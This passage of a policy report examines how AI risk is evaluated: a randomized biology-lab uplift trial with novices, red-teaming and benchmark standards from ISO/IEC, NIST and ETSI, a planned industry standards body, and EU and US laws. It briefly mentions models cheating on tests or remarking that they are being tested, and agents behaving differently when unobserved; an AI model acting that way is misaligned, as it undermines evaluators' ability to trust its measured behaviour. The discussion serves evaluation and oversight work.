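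Suppose 100 people attempt a task with an AI assistant and another 100 attempt it without one. If 66 succeed with the assistant and 60 without it, the uplift is 6 percentage points, or a factor of 1.1. If 4 succeed with it and 2 without it, the uplift is only 2 points but a factor of 2. In the second case, a headline that success "doubled" would be true, although 96 of the 100 people with the assistant still failed. Researchers should therefore publish the counts for both groups.

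Readers can't tell from the word "uplift" which of these figures a study reports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity estimated, or the direction of the effect. Safety researchers mostly use it for abilities that might create a risk, while others use it for any improvement in human performance.

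The result also depends on how well the participants can use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives the example of participants who don't realise they can upload photographs of their experiments and ask what went wrong. Most of the people interviewed for it thought that participants should have training or experience with AI if the study is meant to find the most a model could contribute. Such a study may also need models with their safeguards removed, while a study of what ordinary customers can do would leave the safeguards on. Two careful teams could therefore report very different uplift for the same model.

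The difficulty of the task matters just as much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left little room for AI to improve the results. The paper recommends first specifying who might cause harm and how, then measuring success at several points along the procedure. It also recommends observing how people use the AI system, because a single yes-or-no result doesn't show how to reduce the risk.

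### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone finished. The paper describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no protocols or human guidance.

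The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before the assignment, so this training could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

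That outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |

One more success in the AI group would have made the two completion rates almost equal. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, but they may have been right about the effect of AI, because their expected ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval.

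The AI group did better on some other measures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap of 13.5 points, plus or minus about 15. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways other than AI access.

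When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at many steps and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. It still suggests that AI helped beginners to get started. A half-finished procedure harms nobody, but a person with more than eight weeks might finish it.

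Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models with strong benchmark scores helped so little. Benchmarks may exaggerate the help that beginners get, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner than the others but got them right at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from video than from text.

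The other explanation is that the participants used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, but neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. These levels of use weren't randomly assigned, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so better training could still have raised the uplift.

### What the interval leaves undecided

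Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. (The upper limit is the same as in the main analysis, but the two intervals come from different calculations.)

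Suppose 20% of beginners could complete some task with the internet alone. The trial's estimate implies that about 28% could complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%, so AI could lower their success rate or more than double it. If a regulator restricted every model that at least doubled beginners' success, this trial could not settle whether the rule applied. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift per task is probably modest, which is fair for these participants and models. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that AI doesn't help beginners.

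Modest gains could also accumulate across tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 in each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The pooled model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, which shows no sign of such accumulation, but the interval around it is also wide, from 0.69 to 2.35.

Narrowing these intervals would require a much larger trial. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability takes about 320 people per group, more than four times as many participants. An easier task would need fewer people, but success at it would be weaker evidence about a serious attack.

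The models have changed too. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only for the last two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of models, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real project would be harder in that it would also require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one process, none of which the participants had to do. But a determined group with more time and some trained members might find the work easier.

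### Could an uplift study become a standard?

An uplift study comes closer to measuring harm than any benchmark does, because it tests people using the AI and subtracts what people could do without it. Few other tests in this field have a control group.

Trials with human participants take a lot of time. The sessions in the 2025 trial added up to almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time, and a trial with 640 participants would need about 100,000. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait that long for each one, and by the time the results are out, customers may have moved to a newer model.

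Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safer task that needs similar skills, and readers have to judge how similar it is. The study may still teach the volunteers some of those skills. An ethics board approved the study by Hong's team, and a separate group of advisers assessed the risks of publishing it and authorised publication.

Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced an initial public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the text may still change.

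For two laboratories to get comparable results, a test method for uplift would have to fix at least:

- who takes part, and how much they already know about the subject and about AI;
- which models, tools and safeguards each group gets, and what happens if a new model comes out during the study;
- the task, the time allowed, and the share of people expected to succeed without AI;
- the main outcome, the intermediate steps, and whether the result is a difference or a ratio;
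- the smallest effect the study must be able to detect.

Even then, a second laboratory would have to recruit different people, and a group of engineering students might do better without AI than a group of historians. A pass mark would therefore be premature. A standard reporting format could be useful sooner, because readers who know the counts, the participants and the model versions can at least see why two studies disagree.

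The control group will also become harder to define. To keep AI away from the internet-only group, the researchers had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and four participants still admitted to occasional use. As AI spreads through ordinary software, fewer people will use the internet without it. An internet-only control group also can't show how much a new model adds to the models people already have. A developer who wants to know that before release would need a control group that uses an older model.

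### Cheaper tests between studies

Benchmarks can give evaluators some evidence in the months between trials, even though they do not measure uplift. If a model fails most questions on a subject after a serious effort to elicit its abilities, it probably can't teach that subject to a beginner. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which may only mean that the model helps people who are already experts.

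Benchmarks can also indicate when a trial's results are out of date. Suppose the models in a trial scored 50% on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If a new model scores 52%, the trial's estimate is probably a reasonable guide. If it scores 85%, the estimate is of little use for that model, and the developer should treat the uplift as unknown and apply stronger safeguards until someone runs a new study. The comparison requires the organisers to run the benchmark on the exact models their participants use, and to keep its questions private so that later scores remain comparable.

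Tests built from a trial's records may be better still. Hong's team kept the participants' conversations with the models. An evaluator could give the same beginners' questions to a newer model and have experts check whether it still recommends the wrong materials. This would cost far less than another eight weeks in a laboratory, and it would test the model on questions that beginners asked. It would not measure what people do with the answers, and the later questions in a conversation would no longer fit once the model's replies had changed.

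Studies in which people only write a plan or look up information are a middle option. Hong and colleagues note that most published human studies have been of this kind. These studies include real beginners who have to decide what to ask, but they leave out the manual work. In the 2025 trial, many people who started never finished.

Expert forecasts are the cheapest substitute for a full trial, but the trial's results are a reason to be careful with them. Forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to complete the core sequence, and 4 did. Evaluators need to check forecasts, benchmarks and planning studies against occasional full trials, because one trial cannot show whether uplift rises when these measures do. If two trials with different generations of models found the same uplift while scores on a benchmark had risen sharply, evaluators would have good reason to stop using that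 benchmark as a proxy for uplift.

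## Which testing standards exist, and which are being written?

ISO/IEC, NIST, ETSI and the international network of government testing bodies have all written documents on AI testing. Most of them explain how to choose, run or report a test, but leave the questions and the acceptable score to the evaluator. The two ISO/IEC documents closest to the subject, on red-teaming and on generative AI, were still at an early stage in the first half of 2026.

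### The ISO/IEC series on AI testing

ISO and IEC are writing the 42119 series. Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, came out in November 2025. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or when experts are not ready to agree on a full international standard.

Part 2 applies an older series on ordinary software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The older series describes test processes, templates for test documents and techniques for designing tests. Part 2 adds a risk-based way of choosing among them. Evaluators first list what could go wrong with a system, then pick tests that address those risks. For a household assistant, one risk is advice that starts a fire, so the evaluator would plan questions about fuel. Another is wrong advice in the training data, so the evaluator would check the data. The specification also describes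 specialist tests for data and AI models, measures of how much of a system the tests cover, and an example risk assessment.

Two laboratories could both follow Part 2 and still test the same assistant with different questions, harnesses and graders. An auditor could check that each laboratory had documented a reason for its tests, but could not compare their scores. Part 2 is therefore closer to a management process than to a test method. It also covers every kind of AI system, including expert systems built from hand-written rules, which leaves little room for the problems of chat assistants. Some of its definitions are still useful for testing chat assistants. For example, a note on "ground truth", the answers against which a test scores a system, warns that these answers do not always match the real world. Researchers found such wrong answers in the airline tasks of τ-bench.

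*Red teaming*, Part 7 of the ISO/IEC work, reached stage 20.00 in April 2025, which means that a committee had registered it as a new project. It was still at that stage in March 2026; publication is stage 60.60. Its planned scope includes definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings.

The definitions and reporting procedures could help soonest. Red teams still use the same name for counts of attempts, goals and whole campaigns, and few developers publish both the number of trials and the number of successes. But the scope of Part 7 includes only guidance, while the scopes of Parts 2 and 8 also include requirements. In ISO documents, an organisation must meet the requirements before it can claim to conform, while guidance is advice. If Part 7 keeps its present scope, a red team could leave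 out the number of attempts and no auditor could object. Part 7 is also meant for all types of AI system, so it can hardly set a specific number of attempts or conversation length.

Part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, is narrower, covering systems that receive a text prompt and reply in text. It treats safety as part of quality, includes benchmarks and red-teaming among its methods, and will cover how to analyse, interpret and document results. Singapore is its main promoter, and Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* describes the campaign as global. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at stage 20.00.

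Part 8 builds on Part 7, the red-teaming document, so a delay or a changed definition in Part 7 would affect both. Part 8 excludes images and speech. It also suits agents poorly, because an agent may do harm by deleting a file rather than by writing text. If developers keep turning chat assistants into agents, Part 8 may cover only some of their products by the time it is published.

### Two NIST drafts and a testing programme

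NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network still cited that draft in its guidance in July.

The draft is for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A glossary follows. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging, so some of the draft may describe what NIST hopes evaluators will do rather than what most do now.

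AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks of language models and agents. NIST leaves the detailed statistics to a separate report, AI 800-3. In January, NIST said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and it followed in November with a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) presents a four-stage method with which an organisation designs its own assessment, which is almost the opposite of a common test. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation chooses the properties it wants to know about, then assembles "events" and "tools" that produce data on them. The online shop with the order assistant, for example, might choose privacy and accuracy. One event could be a red-team exercise that tries to extract customers' addresses, and another could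 be a week in which staff check the assistant's answers against the order records.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this tailored assessment with "one-size-fits-all tests". ANSI coordinates standards in the United States. A tailored assessment probably gives the shop better information about its own assistant than any public benchmark. But a second shop would choose different events, so nobody could compare the results. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could also choose easy events. NIST published the draft in August 2026, and the comment period closed on 6 October.

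The third project is a testing service, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. It tests developers' models on unseen data. PYMNTS reports two ways to take part. A researcher with an original dataset can give it to NIST, which runs leading models on it and returns a comparison. A developer can submit a model and learn how it performs against competitors on all the datasets collected so far.

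This design avoids differences between laboratories because NIST tests every model itself with the same data, metrics and scoring. But no second laboratory can check NIST's scores unless NIST shares the hidden data. AITE has little to do with dangerous capabilities or refusals so far. It began with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and the analysis of video for public safety work. NIST planned four phases and limited the first to a few outside models and tasks. It warned that early results would not predict performance in all real uses and that publishing a result would not amount to government approval.

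### ETSI's security standard

ETSI has gone further than ISO/IEC on cybersecurity with EN 304 223, a finished European standard that sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The requirements cover a system from design to retirement and include security testing before release. ETSI does not prescribe particular attacks, a number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate, so two developers can meet the testing requirement with very different amounts of work. The standard also focuses on protecting the AI system from threats such as tampering with its training data, so an assistant could meet it and still give users dangerous advice.

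### What ten governments and institutions agreed on

The most detailed finished guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February, and the full best-practice document followed in July. That document is for outside evaluators who run automated tests built by others, and it mostly covers capability evaluations.

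An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, such as comparing models or assessing the risk of misuse. They next define the property precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the property's components separately. In the household benchmark, a single score would mix knowing that petrol vapour burns with being willing to contradict a user. The evaluator then has to explain why the chosen tasks and metrics fit the definition.

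The evaluator looks for a benchmark only after that. The network recommends surveying public benchmarks and reading some of their questions. The evaluator should check whether the questions are varied and numerous enough, whether they are too easy or too hard, and whether developers may have trained on them. Evaluators should choose automatic grading deliberately, because it draws them toward properties that a machine can score easily. For example, AILuminate's rule on specialised advice rewards disclaimers instead of correct answers.

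For the test procedure, the network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. The scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ if the purpose is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. This would settle part of the argument over ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the harness but not the scoring.

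Evaluators should not tune prompts and settings on the questions they will use for the final score. The network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

That division makes the final score on a small benchmark less precise. A score of 86% on all 500 household questions has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the evaluator keeps only 100 questions for the final score, the margin grows to almost 7. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator who only wants to rank models under fixed settings could skip the tuning and use all 500 questions.

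The evaluator should also record the settings, including the temperature, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and which company ran the model. Companies can run the same openly available model with different memory limits or with its numbers rounded more coarsely, which may make it perform noticeably worse.

If an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts. The network also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human grades to correct a large set of machine grades. In its basic form, the evaluator takes the violation rate that the machine reported for all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and machine grades in the checked sample:

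corrected rate = machine rate on all answers + average of (human grade − machine grade)

In the earlier example, the grader reported violations in 4.7% of 10,000 answers when the true rate was 2%. If people checked 500 of the answers, the corrected rate would be about 2%, plus or minus 1.6 points. But those 500 human grades alone would give a margin of only 1.2 points. The method helps when the grader is more accurate. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.3% of safe answers instead of 3%, the margin would be about 0.7 points. Later versions of the method avoid the loss of precision by giving a poor grader less weight.

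Evaluators should start with small trials, label each version of the code, and keep complete logs of both the tested model and the grader. Comparing such records helped the American, British and Singaporean institutes explain why their GSM8K results differed.

The last step is to look for faults. Evaluators should read records of individual answers, especially failures, for signs of cheating, misunderstood instructions and refusals. If a model mentions that it is being tested, they should report this with the score. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the model is running badly. This check is sensible but can bias the result. An evaluator who searches for errors whenever a score falls below the developer's figure, and stops once they agree, will tend to confirm that figure. A standard could reduce this bias by requiring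 evaluators to publish both the first and corrected scores.

The network leaves many quantities open, such as how many times to repeat a test, how many of the machine's grades people should check, and how closely the two must agree. It also hasn't settled which steps a laboratory with little money should put first. Two careful laboratories could follow all the advice and still publish different scores for the same model. The network built its guidance on the draft of NIST's AI 800-2, so the two documents are not independent confirmations of the same practices. They also use different terms for elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation".

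### What the governments left out

The network excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and assessments that need expert judgement. It also excludes automated tests of refusals, although these resemble the multiple-choice tests it covers. It does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results.

The members have therefore agreed on how to run an existing capability test carefully. They have not yet written down a common way to answer three questions that safety decisions depend on heavily: whether safeguards work, how an agent behaves when nobody is watching, and what score should worry a government.

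The network says it started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and that it may publish guidance on the other kinds later, so the exclusions do not prove that its members disagree. For agents, it refers readers to several existing guides, including NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, and says that many of its own practices also apply to agents. For uplift studies, it refers readers to the research organisation RAND. It recommends nothing for red-teaming or propensity tests. This suggests that agreement on agents and uplift may come first, although a missing reference is weak evidence.

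Red-teaming may be harder to agree on because experts succeed by departing from a procedure. A network document could still standardize the parts that do not limit the attackers, such as how success is defined, what access they receive and how they count attempts. Governments may also hesitate to publish details that would help people misuse a model, which is less of a concern for a reading comprehension test.

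### Shared software and reporting formats

Evaluators can also make their procedures more alike by using the same software. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, send test questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Both include many public benchmarks. The network recommends such tools because many accidental differences arise when each laboratory writes its own code.

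Laboratories that use the same software can still run different tests. If one runs a benchmark in Inspect with worked examples in the prompt and another runs it without them, their scores may differ by several points, as scores did on SQuAD 2.0. If the shared code for reading answers contains an error, every laboratory that uses it will get the same wrong score, and their agreement will look like good evidence that the score is correct. To check whether a result is reproducible, a standards body should have at least one laboratory write its own code from the written procedure.

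Reporting formats require less agreement because developers can keep their own tests. STREAM, a 2025 proposal, covers how developers describe chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with their models. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures and why it is relevant to a threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's abilities, and how the results affected their decisions. STREAM was developed in consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template.

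A developer could complete the whole template for a weak test, but a reader would then see, for example, that the developer allowed only one attempt per question or had no human score for comparison. STREAM is a voluntary proposal for a narrow field. *Eval Factsheets*, the other format described earlier, is broader but was not written specifically for dangerous capabilities.

### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan

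Three leading developers want to write standards of their own. The idea began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing requires expensive computing and skilled staff. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

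Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Some later accounts describe SAFA as already launched, but they come from weak sources, and an announcement from the companies would be better evidence.

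*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the report by 李, lists four proposed functions for SAFA: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, working out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying independent auditors. Certification would fill a gap, because anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor.

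The companies had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called. CAISI already did some testing, but some members of the planning group doubted that it had the resources to keep up with the most advanced models and wanted SAFA to add further tests. Others might reasonably prefer SAFA to stay out of testing, since a body that writes the standard, runs the test and depends on the tested companies for money would have several reasons to be lenient.

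The scope of the standards was also in dispute. SAFA would choose the criteria and benchmarks used to decide which models need an evaluation. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Any threshold based on a benchmark would have the same measurement problems as the benchmark itself. If SAFA set the threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would need an evaluation when tested with one harness but not with the other.

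The companies are modelling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. The comparison with FINRA is weak on enforcement. A developer could presumably leave SAFA or never join, but US brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency also supervises FINRA's work.

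The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled. According to 李, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

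Smaller competitors object to who would write the rules. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, though he agreed that AI needs guardrails. His company competes with them, but the concern does not depend on his motives. A large developer can easily pay for weeks of outside testing before each release, but a small one may not be able to. The founders could also favour tests on which their own models already do well. Anthropic's models, for instance, had the lowest attack success rates in *XL-SafetyBench*, so a standard with a strict limit on that measure would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for its rivals. Such a limit could still be right, but outsiders would need to see the evidence for it.

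## What do laws require, and who checks the results?

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess their models and to describe how they did it, either publicly or to officials. The developer usually chooses the benchmarks and decides what score is acceptable. The value of these laws therefore depends heavily on whether anyone competent and independent examines the results.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

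The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, which in practice means red-teaming.

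Europe has no harmonised standard for these evaluations yet, so Article 55 gives providers two other ways to comply. They can rely on an approved code of practice until a standard appears, or show the Commission that another method is adequate. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing code as offering one. A company that follows the code can demonstrate compliance in a recognised way, but its legal position is weaker than it would be under a standard.

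Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. If Meta provides a model in this group, it still has to meet Article 55 and justify its own method of doing so.

### What the Code of Practice demands of a test

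The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before they put a model on the market, they must run evaluations that meet these conditions:

- The results are reproducible, and valid both within the test and outside it.
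- Elicitation is at least as good as what a relevant attacker could manage, and the tools and harness match the way customers are likely to use the model.
- Where the provider relies on a safeguard to keep the risk acceptable, evaluators test that safeguard under attack.
- Evaluators have relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and to a version with few safeguards.
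- Evaluators have enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days.

These conditions address several problems evaluators have run into. The second condition, for example, would make it hard to defend a low score from a harness that discards the model's reasoning, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

A provider can meet the reproducibility condition without anyone repeating the test. It only has to give enough of its data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. But the three government institutes that ran GSM8K on the same model found their mistakes only because they could compare results.

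The code also sets no pass mark. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, divides each risk into tiers and decides which level of risk it will accept. Two companies could therefore get identical results on a hacking test and reach opposite decisions while both following the code. Each would have to justify its criteria to the AI Office.

### When a benchmark score removes the need for outside evaluators

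Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but still failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also have no other reason to expect materially more risk. Benchmark scores can therefore determine whether outsiders examine a model, although the code does not specify which benchmarks to use.

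This gives the provider a reason to prefer low scores, and small benchmarks could make the exception easier to misuse. Suppose the reference model scores 60% and the new one 62%. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, and with 100 questions it is over 13. A company that treated every difference within the margin as no difference could qualify more easily by using fewer questions. To prevent this, the code requires the margin of error to be negligible and asks for a wide safety margin, but it gives no number for either.

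A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the code's full risk assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model could therefore become the reference without having met the code's conditions for testing.

### What the Commission can do

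The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, and its fines can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

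The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents providers in dealings with the office. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts evaluate it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

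The office may not have the staff for many evaluations of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

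### Rules in the United States and Australia

The table compares the European rules with measures elsewhere. "Large developers" means those above thresholds in the law concerned.

| Measure | Who is covered | What it asks for | Test method | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | "Standardised protocols", none named | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
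| California SB 53 | Large developers | A published safety framework and risk assessments | Developer's choice | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to verify AI systems | Expertise, credible methods and independence | Working groups will identify standards | A state agency designates the organisations | January 2027; agency must act by January 2028 |
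| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Standards of independence, transparency and integrity | None named | State registry | Signed September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published safety protocols | Developer's choice | State oversight office and attorney general | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | AI developers | Assessment by verification organisations | Not settled | Verification organisations | Bill introduced July 2026 |
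| Australia's proposal | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Risk management and independent evaluation | Not settled | Proposed regulator, with the AI Safety Institute | No date |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Monitoring of abilities and behaviour | None named | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the country's first safety law for the most advanced AI. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers with revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic harm. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments, report the results and disclose whether outside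 evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that an ordinary system card can meet these requirements, and that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

A developer can comply with SB 53 without hiring anyone from outside. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an assembly committee proposed in 2025 that annual third-party audits begin in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Both are possible, though the company would have to act publicly. A company that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation,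 far below the European maximum for a large company.

The same critique cites New York's RAISE Act as a stronger model, based on an earlier text that required reasonable safety protocols. New York's governor later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53, with published protocols, a duty to report incidents within 72 hours and a new oversight office. Illinois's SB 315 differs by providing for third-party audits, though the auditors may only check whether a developer followed its own framework rather than retest the model.

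SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026 together with AB 1405, creates official "independent verification organisations". *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary for developers. Under the original bill, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this provision. Removing it avoids giving legal protection based on tests whose validity nobody has established, but also gives developers less reason to volunteer.

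California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. On 18 September the governor ordered an expert group to recommend within two months ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verification organisations. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. CNBC reports that Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of such organisations, helped draft the bill and that OpenAI supports the verification provision. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

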